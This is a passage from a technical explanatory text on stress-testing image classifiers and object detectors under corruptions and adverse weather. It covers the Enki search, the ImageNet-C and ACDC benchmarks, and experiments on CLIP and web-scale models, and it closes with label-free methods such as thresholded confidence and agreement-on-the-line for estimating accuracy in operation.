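2. It joins the first part of one parent's genome to the last part of another's. A new drop may get its position from one parent and its radius and blur from the other.
3. It shifts some of the values slightly at random.
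4. It runs the network under the new contexts and records the phenomes.
5. It adds sufficiently novel contexts to an archive. If the archive is full, it removes those that contribute least to its diversity.

The novelty of a phenome p is its mean distance to the k nearest phenomes in the archive:

novelty(p) = (1/k) · Σᵢ ‖p − pᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest pᵢ

For example, a phenome might contain only two numbers, the F-scores for cats and for trucks. A new drop gives (0.40, 0.60), and the archive contains (0.50, 0.60), (0.85, 0.88) and (0.90, 0.90). The distances are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.58. With k = 2, the novelty is (0.10 + 0.53)/2, or about 0.32. Another drop with behaviour (0.88, 0.89) scores only 0.03, even if it looks unlike anything in the archive, because two archived contexts already have nearly the same effect.

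Unless the user rescales the parts of the phenome, the search will mainly diversify which neurons are active, and will diversify accuracy only as a side effect. An activation pattern has one entry for every neuron, and a difference in 1,000 neurons gives a distance of about 32. Differences in ten F-scores, each between 0 and 1, give a distance of at most 3.2.

Langford ran Enki for 50 generations with 10 contexts in each population, or roughly 500 tested contexts, using an archive of 50 and k = 3. Langford tested a 20-layer network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and an object detector, RetinaNet, on KITTI, a collection of driving photographs. RetinaNet's recall, the share of labelled objects it found, was 88% on ordinary validation images.

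After 30 generations of Enki's raindrop search, the archive had shifted towards large drops near the centre of the picture, which produced the widest range of accuracies. Enki tests each context on many images at once, so this finding applies to a kind of raindrop across images. DeepTest and DeepXplore tie each alteration to one source picture, so their results are harder to generalise.

### How hard were the tests?

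Langford then altered the test images with the archived contexts and compared the result with test sets from DeepTest and from random contexts. The figures show by how many percentage points the original network did worse on Enki's images (accuracy for CIFAR-10, recall for KITTI):

| Condition | CIFAR-10, against DeepTest | CIFAR-10, against random | KITTI, against DeepTest | KITTI, against random |
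|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 50.3 | 52.8 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
| Contrast | 44.6 | 48.4 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| Raindrop | 16.9 | 17.9 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| All combined | 37.6 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 4.9 |

Enki's tests were the hardest in every row, but the margins varied widely. For the combined conditions on KITTI, its lead over DeepTest was only one point.

The CIFAR-10 gaps for brightness and contrast, all above 44 points, need a closer look because both ranges include images that no classifier could recognise. Langford let brightness vary from 0, a black image, to 1, the original. Contrast had the same range, with a uniform grey image at 0. At a brightness of 0, all images are identical, so a classifier gives the same answer every time and, with ten equally common categories, is right 10% of the time. Values just above 0 are hardly better. At a brightness of 0.02, the 256 levels of an ordinary image file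 shrink to about six.

A rough calculation suggests that such images had a large effect. The network almost certainly scored no higher on the randomly darkened images than the 91% it scored on clean ones, so it must have averaged about 38% or less on Enki's. Contexts spread evenly between 10% and 91% accuracy would average around 50%. The archive therefore seems to contain a disproportionate number of very dark images, as one would expect, because the search rewards unusual behaviour and a black image produces a lot of it.

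Enki found a hard region that random sampling mostly missed, but much of that region may be impossible for any network to classify. Langford takes the low accuracy as evidence of gaps in the training data, but no training data would let a network classify an unreadable image. The raindrop results are more convincing, although the largest drop covers about a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. It would be fairer to have people label darkened images first, set the lower limit where they begin to fail, and run the search again above it.

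Langford's comparison also measures difficulty without counting distinct failures, so a method that found one terrible context and repeated it fifty times would score best on average accuracy. The dissertation's plots show that Enki's contexts are spread more evenly over accuracy and neuron coverage than random ones, which is better support for a method meant to find diverse contexts.

Enki needs only numbers that describe a system's behaviour, not gradients, so it also works on systems without a neural network. Langford used it in simulation on the throttle controller of a one-fifth-scale truck. Enki searched for speed commands that the controller followed badly, and a second evolutionary program adjusted the controller's settings to handle them. In preliminary results, the new settings produced smaller errors over a wider range of commands.

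### Training on what Enki found

The archived contexts can also be used for training. Langford retrained his networks from scratch with them and, for comparison, trained others the same way with random contexts. The result therefore doesn't show that one can repair an existing network without retraining it.

To compare the networks, he measured how much a condition disturbs the output. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence expresses how far one set of shares is from another:

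D(p, q) = Σⱼ pⱼ · ln(pⱼ/qⱼ)

It is zero if the two are identical. For each image x, Langford computed the divergence between the output for the clear version and the output under every context, took the largest value and inverted it:

ψ(x) = 1 / max over g of D(P(x), P(T(g, x)))

The network's robustness is the mean of ψ over all test images. On CIFAR-10, training with Enki's contexts raised robustness by 2.7 to 5.0 over the original network, depending on the condition, and by 0.5 to 1.7 over training with random contexts. On KITTI, the gains were 1.2 to 5.8 over the original network and 0.7 to 2.4 over training with random contexts.

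An engineer cannot translate these numbers into missed pedestrians, and the inversion makes them hard to interpret. Suppose a network with two categories gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clear image. If the worst raindrop changes them to 0.6 and 0.4, ψ is 4.4, and if it only changes them to 0.8 and 0.2, ψ is 27. An image whose output barely changes can score in the hundreds, so a few very stable images can dominate the mean and hide the ones that fail. The measure also does not use the correct label, so a network that consistently classifies a picture of a cat as a truck, with and without rain, gets an excellent score.

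The KITTI comparison also uses few networks. In a paired t-test, t = μ/(σ/√n), where μ is the mean difference, σ its standard deviation and n the number of pairs. Solving for n with the published values gives two to five pairs for KITTI, fewer than the dissertation's stated minimum of ten trials. The same calculation gives five to seven pairs for CIFAR-10. Two of the eight KITTI comparisons have a p-value of 0.05, the usual significance threshold.

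Accuracy is easier to interpret, and it also improved on the altered test images, both with Enki's contexts and with random ones. Training on simulated conditions therefore helped, unsurprisingly. Enki's contexts are plausibly better training material than random ones for CIFAR-10, but the evidence for KITTI is weak. Some of the advantage may also be specific to the 50 archived contexts. Langford suggests varying them slightly during training to prevent this, but did not do so, to compare the exact contexts each method had selected.

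### Mapping the border

For some decisions, an engineer needs to know how large a raindrop can get before the network fails, rather than which raindrop is worst. One such decision is how to define the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work.

When a condition has one parameter, a border between success and failure is easy to find. If a network recognises a car in clear air but misses it in fog with β = 0.12, one can test the midpoint, keep the half in which the answer changes, and repeat. Ten halvings locate a border to within about 0.0001 per metre. The search finds only one border, and there may be others, because a network can fail at one density and recover at a slightly higher one.

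With several parameters, the border becomes a surface, and the largest safe drop depends on where that surface lies. DeepJanus, which Vincenzo Riccio and Paolo Tonella published in 2020, maps such a border with pairs of nearly identical inputs. The network handles one input in each pair correctly and fails on the other, so the border must run between them. An evolutionary search looks for pairs whose members are close together but which are far from other pairs, so that they spread along the border. Riccio and Tonella tested DeepJanus on handwritten digits and on a lane-keeping network in a driving simulator.

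The pairs also help show whether a failure is reasonable. If the border lies where people can no longer read the digit either, the network is doing about as well as can be expected, but if the failing member is still clearly legible, there is something to repair. A search of this kind wouldn't have moved towards black images the way Enki's brightness search probably did, because images deep inside a region where everything fails are of no use to it.

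### Failures in words

All these searches need a simulated condition and a list of its parameters. Langford notes that Enki can discover harmful combinations of conditions already in the list, but can't explore snow unless somebody has written a function for snow. To help build the list, an engineer can ask a language model what a roadside camera in a port might encounter, and the answer may include salt crust on the lens or glare from wet containers. An image generator can then produce examples for a first test. These are only suggestions, and they will be weakest for conditions people rarely write about.

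Other methods look for what observed failures have in common. They use vision-language models, which are trained on captioned images and can score how well a sentence fits an image. LADDER (2025) searches for sentences that fit a classifier's errors better than its successes. A language model uses these sentences to propose explanations, such as "the network fails when the bird is not near water". LADDER then tests each explanation by comparing accuracy on images with and without that feature. HiBug2 (2025) generates a list of visual attributes relevant to the task, then searches for combinations with unusually many errors. It also predicts error-prone combinations missing from the validation data.

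A sentence describing the failures is far more useful to an engineer than fifty parameter lists, but it can be convincing and still wrong. Rainy streets are often dark too, so a description may mention rain when darkness caused the errors. A simulation can separate the two by adding rain to bright pictures and darkness to dry ones. A description can also be based on a chance result. If a program tests 200 combinations that have no effect, about ten will look significant at the usual 5% level, so any description needs a second test on new images.

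If no validation image shows fog, no description of the failures will mention fog. For unseen conditions, methods that describe failures therefore have to work on simulated images, and the model that writes the descriptions must be able to interpret images despite the simulated fog.

### The worst case and the likely case

Suppose a search has found that nearly total darkness reduces accuracy from 91% to 10%, while light drizzle reduces it to 81%. Darkness is clearly the worse context. But if a camera meets such darkness for one hour in 10,000 and drizzle for 500, drizzle causes about 60 times as many additional errors. These are two different quantities:

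worst case = max over g of R(g)

average case = E[R(g)], with g drawn from p(g)

Enki ignores p(g), the probability of each context in actual use. Langford intended this, so that the archive would show the whole range of behaviour, but it means that the average accuracy over an archive is not an estimate of the accuracy to expect on the road. This is hard to correct afterwards, because reweighting a biased sample requires knowing how likely each item was to enter it, and nobody knows that for the survivors of 50 generations of selection.

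Random sampling is the right tool for estimating average-case performance, provided that the draws follow p(g), for example by using weather records, and not a uniform distribution over all settings. A search is better for finding rare failures with serious consequences, which an average would hide.

Adaptive stress testing combines the two by looking for the *most likely* way to fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it for a system that prevents collisions between aircraft, and researchers later applied it to self-driving cars. It treats a test as a sequence of small disturbances, such as a gust, a noisy sensor reading or a pedestrian's change of pace. A probability model gives each disturbance a likelihood, and the search tries to maximise

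Σₜ log p(gₜ), on the condition that the sequence ends in a failure.

If the disturbances are independent, this is the same as maximising the probability of the whole sequence, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The search would therefore rank ten disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each (a joint probability of about 1 in 1,000) above two with a probability of 0.01 each (1 in 10,000). Until it finds a failure, the program also rewards near misses, for instance according to how close the car came to the pedestrian. It usually chooses the disturbances with reinforcement learning or a tree search like those in game-playing programs.

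The ranking is only as good as the probability model, which is often a guess for unseen conditions. Weather records show how often heavy rain falls, but not how often a drop blocks the view of a cyclist just as the car turns. An engineer can rerun the search with several plausible models. A failure that ranks near the top under all of them deserves attention first.

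## How large are the losses, and do web-scale models escape them?

A search like Enki's targets the weaknesses of one network, so each network gets different tests. Comparing networks requires a benchmark, a fixed set of altered images that everyone uses. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known one, ImageNet-C.

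### The ImageNet-C score

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied the 15 two-dimensional effects of Common Corruptions to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs at five severities each, producing 3.75 million test images. Three corruptions add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness changes) and four are digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network handles corruptions it has not seen.

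Fog usually hides more of an object than a change of brightness does, so the raw error rates are hard to compare. The benchmark therefore divides them by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

E(s, c) is the share of images the network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and CE is the corruption error. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average CE over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

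Here is an example with invented error rates, in per cent, for only two corruptions:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, AlexNet | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Fog, new network | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 210 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 45 | 47 | 50 | 55 | 63 | 260 |
| Brightness, new network | 25 | 26 | 28 | 32 | 45 | 156 |

The corruption error is 210/350 = 60% for fog and 156/260 = 60% for brightness, so the mCE is also 60%. Yet on average the new network gets 42% of the foggy images and 31% of the brightened ones wrong. In the densest fog it gets 65% wrong, which the mCE doesn't show.

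The score also mixes robustness with general quality, so Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative version that first subtracts each network's error on clean images. If that error is 40% for AlexNet and 20% for the new network, the relative score is (210 − 100)/(350 − 200) = 73% for fog and (156 − 100)/(260 − 200) = 93% for brightness. When the brightness changes, the new network loses nearly as much accuracy as AlexNet, and most of its apparent advantage comes from its lower error on clean images.

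Real networks of the time showed much the same pattern. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7% in 2019, and its scores for individual corruptions ranged from 57% for brightness to 89% for a blur that imitates frosted glass. But its clean error was also much lower than AlexNet's (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50 by the relative measure.

An engineer interested in weather should look at the separate values for each corruption, because only four of the 15 involve weather. Halving ResNet-50's errors under the three kinds of noise would lower its mCE from 76.7% to about 68.5%, even if its errors in fog stayed the same.

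Even the accuracy under a single corruption doesn't show what happens to individual images. If fog causes new errors on 12% of the images and happens to correct old errors on another 4%, accuracy falls by only 8 points. Accuracy doesn't change at all if the network still classifies an image correctly but its confidence drops below the level at which the system accepts an answer. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies such changes by comparing the clean and altered versions of each image.

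They also used these comparisons to decide which images to test with a real camera. For each of 44 classifiers, they ranked images by the average probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer under simulated corruptions. They then checked the rankings against photographs of the same images, taken from a screen or a paper print. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images ranked riskiest contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% of those on prints. Ranking by confidence on the clean image would have found 58% and 36%. Simulated corruptions therefore help somewhat to predict which images will fail when photographed, although photographing a print is very different from photographing a street in the rain.

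ImageNet-C has become much easier since 2019. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision networks in *LAION-C*, many of them trained on huge image collections from the web, and found that average accuracy on ImageNet-C stayed close to or above 60%. The strongest networks lost little accuracy even at the higher severities. In the researchers' view, these corruptions may no longer be new to the networks, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed pictures.

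### Losses on real roads

Real photographs of bad weather are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that the test sets are still small, such as the 101 foggy photographs that Sakaridis and colleagues used. ACDC, the collection of driving photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness, is larger, with 1,600 images for training, 406 for validation and 2,000 for testing, according to *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026). Even so, it has only about 100 validation images for each condition.

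The usual score for segmentation is the mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each category, this is the area where the prediction and label overlap divided by the total area they cover, and the results are averaged over all categories. If the network gets a car's shape right but places it a third of its width too far to the left, the score for that car is 50%.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, trained a segmentation network on clear street images only and compared it with one that also had real images of bad weather and darkness. Both use REIN, a method that leaves a large pretrained network frozen and trains small additions to it. The scores are mIoU in per cent on ACDC's validation images:

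| Condition | Trained on clear images | Trained on all conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6 | 78.8 |
| Fog | 83.5 | 85.5 |
| Rain | 78.7 | 82.4 |
| Snow | 77.0 | 82.5 |
| Night | 57.8 | 62.1 |

Compared with clear weather, darkness lowers the score by about 21 points, while rain and snow barely change it. The score in fog is even higher than in clear weather. Fog doesn't help a camera, so the foggy photographs probably show easier scenes, perhaps emptier roads. The differences between rows therefore don't reflect the weather alone. Comparing the columns is safer because the test images are the same, and it shows that real training images raise the score by 4 to 6 points in rain, snow and darkness.

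Even with such images, night remains by far the hardest condition. *LiDSeg* (2026) reports the same for much smaller networks trained on ACDC, which reach 54.9% to 56.0% at night. Its plausible explanation is that fog, rain and snow mainly scatter and weaken light, which changes all three colour channels in a similar way, so a network can learn one correction for these conditions.

Object detectors show larger losses, and the type of object matters as much as the weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images, and tested them on ACDC. It scored them with mAP50, which counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, and combines missed objects and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. The detectors scored 0.77 to 0.84 on cars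 in fog and snow, and 0.56 to 0.65 at night. On pedestrians, they scored 0.46 to 0.58 in fog and snow, and 0.31 to 0.42 in rain and at night.

The figures for buses are 0.66 in fog, 0.20 in rain and 0.07 at night. Buses are much rarer than cars in street photographs, so a few unrepresentative images may account for part of this drop. Even so, an average over all objects would mostly reflect the cars and make the detectors look more dependable than they are.

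Networks have nevertheless improved a lot on ACDC. According to Shapiro and colleagues, the older methods DAFormer and HRDA reached 56% to 65% on its test images, even though they had adapted to unlabeled bad-weather photographs from ACDC. REIN and a similar method, VLTSeg, reach about 78% without using any of those photographs. Both build on very large pretrained networks, which may be more robust or may simply have had bad-weather images in their pretraining data.

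### Web-scale models in the dark

A web-scale model is a network trained on hundreds of millions of images or more, mostly collected automatically from the internet. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) compared SAM3 with two detectors, the small, fast YOLOv8 and the larger CoDETR. SAM3 is a recent segmentation model from Meta that finds objects from a text description. The scores below are percentages for highway images, averaged over ten overlap requirements from 50% to 95%, which makes them stricter than mAP50.

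| Condition | YOLOv8 | CoDETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 34.9 | 54.6 | 50.1 |
| Low light | 36.1 | 62.1 | 60.5 |
| Fog | 16.8 | 42.8 | 55.7 |
| Rain | 19.5 | 47.2 | 43.5 |
| Snow | 25.7 | 53.3 | 48.4 |
| No light | 12.9 | 25.6 | 26.8 |

Fog halves YOLOv8's score compared with sunlight but doesn't hurt SAM3. Without light, YOLOv8, SAM3 and CoDETR all lose about half their score or more, and SAM3 is barely ahead of CoDETR. The result varies by location, though, and SAM3 keeps 47.9% on unlit residential roads. Some of the loss may also come from lower confidence, since the comparison discarded every detection below 0.5 confidence. A lower threshold at night might recover some objects but also produce more false alarms.

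Other tests of web-scale models on ACDC are harder to interpret. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tested models that accept category names as text. These models were trained on seven street categories and then had to label 19, so the categories changed along with the weather. They scored roughly 37% to 45%, far below the 75% that Shapiro and colleagues' network reached overall after training on clear images. One model scored 86% on roads and 6% on traffic signs, but the weather may have little to do with that difference, because signs are small, hard to outline, and possibly unfamiliar as a category.

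Large-scale training on images from the relevant field doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared 16 image encoders on satellite and aerial pictures with simulated clouds and other disturbances. An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, from which a small added layer computes the answer. On four classification datasets, the encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial pictures were no more stable than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. By severity 3, the encoders' ranking on clean images did little to predict their ranking on disturbed ones. D'Amour and colleagues had found much the same for networks that differed only in their random seed.

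All these figures are also for single images. A network that steers a car or a robot arm changes what its camera sees next, so one missed object can lead to a series of unfamiliar views or have no effect. A loss of 20 points in segmentation therefore can't be used to predict how many manoeuvres will fail, and driving or robot policies need separate tests in which the system acts on its own output.

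### Robustness or coverage?

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, was one of the first web-scale models to do well on benchmarks where earlier networks had done poorly. This vision-language model classifies a picture by comparing it with short sentences such as "a photo of a dog". It may have succeeded because training at that scale produces features that work under any condition, or because the training data includes examples of nearly every condition. Only the first explanation gives reason to expect good results under conditions that are rare even on the web.

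Two experiments tested this by removing images from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, and retraining CLIP from scratch. Both used drawings and other artistic renditions rather than weather.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested whether CLIP recognises sketches because it has seen nearly identical ones in its training data, LAION. Similarity did seem to matter. CLIP classified about 35% of the test sketches correctly when LAION had nothing close to them, and up to 69% when it had a near copy. To find out how much of CLIP's performance this explains, the researchers found the image in the ordinary ImageNet training set that was most similar to each test sketch, then deleted every LAION image that was even more similar. This left LAION no closer to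 the test sketches than ImageNet is.

Removing close matches to the test sketches cut 8.3 million of the 201 million images in CLIP's training set, which the researchers had already deduplicated and combined with ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14%. Close matches therefore explained only about 5 points of CLIP's lead of roughly 36, and the researchers concluded that CLIP had learned more general features from the size and variety of its data.

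But the pruned collection still contained many other sketches. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure might delete similar sketches of dogs and leave thousands of sketched cats. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that at least 6.4% of the images in such a pruned collection were renditions. To remove the whole style, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, trained a classifier on most of them, and kept only images that it classified as natural with high confidence. This left 57 million images, which they named LAION-Natural. On a validation set, 98% of the images that passed the filter were natural.

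They trained CLIP on this collection and on others of the same size. Accuracies are in per cent, on test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong style:

| Training images (57 million) | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Models trained without renditions were less than half as accurate on renditions as models trained with them, but no less accurate on natural images. The ratio stayed about the same for collections from 4 to 57 million images, so more photographs of the same kind didn't close the gap. The researchers expect this to hold for larger collections. That is plausible, but current models train on far more images than they could test.

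The results are consistent with each other if a network needs training examples of a style on some objects but not on every object. A CLIP trained on sketched cats and photographed dogs can often recognise a sketched dog, whereas a CLIP trained without any sketches does much worse. The 2024 experiment also supports this explanation, because training sets with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Scale then widens the range of styles and objects in training and gives the network some ability to combine them, but most of the benefit disappears for an entirely unfamiliar style.

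It is uncertain whether fog works the same way. Repeating the experiment would require removing every foggy photograph from a web-scale collection, and there is no obvious boundary between light haze and clear air. Light fog also leaves texture and outline partly visible, whereas a drawing changes both completely. A network trained without foggy images might therefore lose less than CLIP did without drawings. The clear-weather results on ACDC would fit that, but REIN's pretrained network had probably seen some fog too.

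### Distortions that the web doesn't contain

Li and colleagues designed new conditions instead of removing existing ones from the training data. Their six distortions are so odd that even a web-scale collection is unlikely to contain many examples. One rebuilds the picture from small tiles of other photographs, chosen to roughly match its colours. A second redraws the picture as bent vertical lines, a third shifts blocks of it sideways and displaces the colours, and a fourth alternates bright and dark squares like a chessboard. The last two cover the picture with geometric shapes or with small patches of other photographs.

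They applied each distortion at five intensities to 4,368 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories, such as dogs, boats and musical instruments. For comparison, 19 people classified distorted images in a darkened room. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The scores are accuracies in per cent, averaged over all intensities:

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 | Best person |
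|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of photographs | 48.8 | 42.8 | 28.0 | 58.0 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 | 55.3 |
| Shifted blocks and colours | 70.8 | 65.1 | 20.8 | 78.7 |
| Bright and dark squares | 97.2 | 80.1 | 23.4 | 63.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 | 40.4 |
| Patches of photographs | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 | 35.7 |
| All six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 19.9 | 55.2 |

EVA-G, a very large vision network, had the best overall score. ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. The average person scored 47.0%, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the two chat models in the test, scored 50.2%. Both chat models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so these scores describe only that generation.

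A low score might mean that the distortion had destroyed the picture, as with the nearly black images in Langford's brightness tests. Li and colleagues checked this by training one network on more than 336,000 distorted images. Its accuracy on vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, and on the mosaic from 45.2% to 80.6%. Most pictures therefore still held enough information to identify the category, though not necessarily in a form a person would use.

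Li and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the best networks really have become better at handling unexpected input. Their table supports this, since two networks of the same type scored 36.4% and 57.3% even though both were trained on LAION and then on ImageNet. Coverage of the training data therefore can't explain the difference. The higher-scoring network is much larger and divides the image into finer pieces.

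The claim that networks now beat people is weaker. At the highest intensity, the geometric shapes cover about 93% of the object and the patches about 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that networks then classify the visible background, for instance by recognising water and answering "fish" or "boat". That raises the score on this test but would work poorly for detecting a pedestrian in front of a wall. People did better than EVA-G on the mosaic, the lines and the shifted blocks, which scramble the picture but leave all of it visible. The average over the six distortions therefore depends on how many of each kind the designers included.

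People and networks also fail on different images. One can measure this with

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and pₑ is the share one would expect by chance. If both are right 60% of the time, chance alone gives 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. An observed agreement of 64% then gives κ = 0.25. Most values in the study lay between 0.15 and 0.45, so a person's impression that an image is still easy to recognise is an unreliable guide to whether the network will get it right.

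### When the training data are secret

OpenAI and Google haven't published the images used to train their chat models, so outsiders can't search them for conditions such as foggy streets and usually search a public collection instead. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words, and easily found similar images. If a condition is common in LAION, we can reasonably assume that other web-scale models were trained on it too. If it is missing, it is less certain that those models weren't, since a company may own images that never appeared on the web, such as recordings from test cars.

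They also compared whole collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the average and spread of their features. The distance was about 70 between LAION and their own distorted images, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The new distortions are therefore less typical of the web, but they could still be present in it. A few thousand similar images among hundreds of millions would hardly change the average, yet might be enough for a network to learn from. Looking up the nearest neighbours of each test image, as in the 2023 experiment with CLIP, is more informative, but it requires access to the collection or a good substitute.

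Their remaining evidence that the new distortions are less familiar is that networks that do well on ImageNet-C do much worse on them. This evidence is weak on its own because people find the distortions hard too, so a low score may come from a distortion hiding the object rather than from its being unfamiliar. A high score is also ambiguous, since it may come from robustness or from training on similar conditions.

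Photographs taken after a model's release can't be in its training data, but older pictures of the same condition can, so new photographs don't guarantee that the condition is new to the model. A newly invented distortion is a safer test, at least until copies of it spread over the web, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on theirs. But such distortions are artificial, and nobody has shown that a network that recognises mosaics well will cope better with a sandstorm.

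Testing a model on labelled photographs of fog from the intended camera shows how well it performs in fog, whatever it was trained on. Its training history matters for predicting how it will perform in conditions that are also missing from the test. If a model handles fog because it was trained on a million foggy photographs, there is little reason to expect it to handle images taken through a lens crusted with salt.

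## How can failure be noticed in operation, without labels?

A delivery robot's network still returns answers when there is salt on the camera lens. The images it receives in operation have no labels, so the operator can't compute its accuracy. The only available signals are the images, the outputs and the activations inside the network. A monitor is a component that uses such signals at run time to judge whether the network's output can be trusted.

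After a foggy week, a fleet manager wants to know how accurate the network was on average, while a monitor in a moving car has a fraction of a second to judge whether the network is right about the current image. Average accuracy is easier to estimate because overestimates on some images can cancel out underestimates on others.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The obvious way to estimate a network's accuracy without labels is to average its confidence in its answers. An average of 80% would suggest that about 80% of the answers are right, provided the network is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Engineers can calibrate a network on validation data, but it may not stay calibrated when conditions change. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that calibration got worse as the corruption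 of the images got stronger.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that doesn't take the confidence values literally. They call it average thresholded confidence. It uses labelled validation images to choose a threshold t so that

share of validation images with confidence below t = validation error

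and then, on new images without labels, it computes

estimated accuracy = share of new images with confidence of at least t

Suppose a network gets 10% of its validation images wrong. The threshold is then the confidence level that 10% of all the validation images fall below, perhaps 0.62. If 35% of a week's foggy images fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy in fog is 65%.

The method doesn't assume that every answer below the threshold is wrong. It assumes that two groups are equally large: correct answers below the threshold and wrong answers above it. The choice of t guarantees this on the validation images, but nothing guarantees it in fog. Here is an example with invented counts for 10,000 images each:

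| Images | Below t, wrong | Below t, right | Above t, wrong | Above t, right | Estimate | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 600 | 400 | 400 | 8,600 | 90% | 90% |
| Fog, groups still balanced | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | 65% | 65% |
| Fog, more confident errors | 2,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 65% | 50% |

Without labels, the last two rows look identical. The estimate will be too high if fog makes the network confidently wrong, for example when fog completely hides pedestrians and the network reports an empty road.

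Garg and colleagues tested the method, which needs no labels and very little computation, on simulated corruptions, repeated data collections and new subgroups of known categories. They report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

The method needs a fairly large batch. With 1,000 independent images, an estimate of 65% can vary by about 3 points either way by chance. Neighbouring video frames show nearly the same scene, so 1,000 consecutive frames give a much less precise estimate. Collecting them at ten frames a second also takes 100 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h drives 1.4 km. A fleet manager can therefore use the method to detect that something went wrong in last week's fog, but it is too slow for deciding when a car should brake.

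### Lines through accuracy and agreement

Another approach uses many networks instead of one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the accuracy of many networks on ordinary test data against their accuracy on shifted data. On many datasets, including new versions of ImageNet, satellite pictures and photographs from wildlife cameras, the points lay close to a straight line:

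Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where each percentage point is harder to gain. Once a and b are known, we can predict another network's accuracy under the shift from its clean accuracy alone.

But finding a and b takes labelled images from the shifted conditions, and these are missing. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) instead measured how often two networks give the same answer, which needs no labels. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between pairs of networks also followed one, with nearly the same a and b, so one can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate accuracy.

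For example, suppose one pair of networks agrees on 85% of clean images and 60% of foggy ones, while another pair agrees on 95% and 80%. On the bell-curve scale, the line through these two points has a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of −0.75. For a network with 91% accuracy on clean images, the line predicts about 71% accuracy in fog. A real application would use many more pairs.

The line doesn't always exist. Miller and colleagues found much weaker correlations for some of the simulated corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for tissue images from different hospitals. The 50 networks of D'Amour and colleagues showed no line either, because their clean accuracies were too similar to reveal a slope. A line fitted to networks with clean accuracies between 60% and 95% is useful for rough predictions, but it gives the same prediction for any two networks at 91%.

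Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy did not follow a line, agreement did not either. A user who sees scattered agreement points therefore has reason to distrust the prediction. They observed this pattern in the shifts they tested but did not prove that it always holds. As with DeepXplore, networks that all make the same mistake in fog would keep agreeing while their accuracy fell. The method also requires several networks for the same task, and a customer who bought one finished network may not have others.

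### Why every estimate needs an assumption

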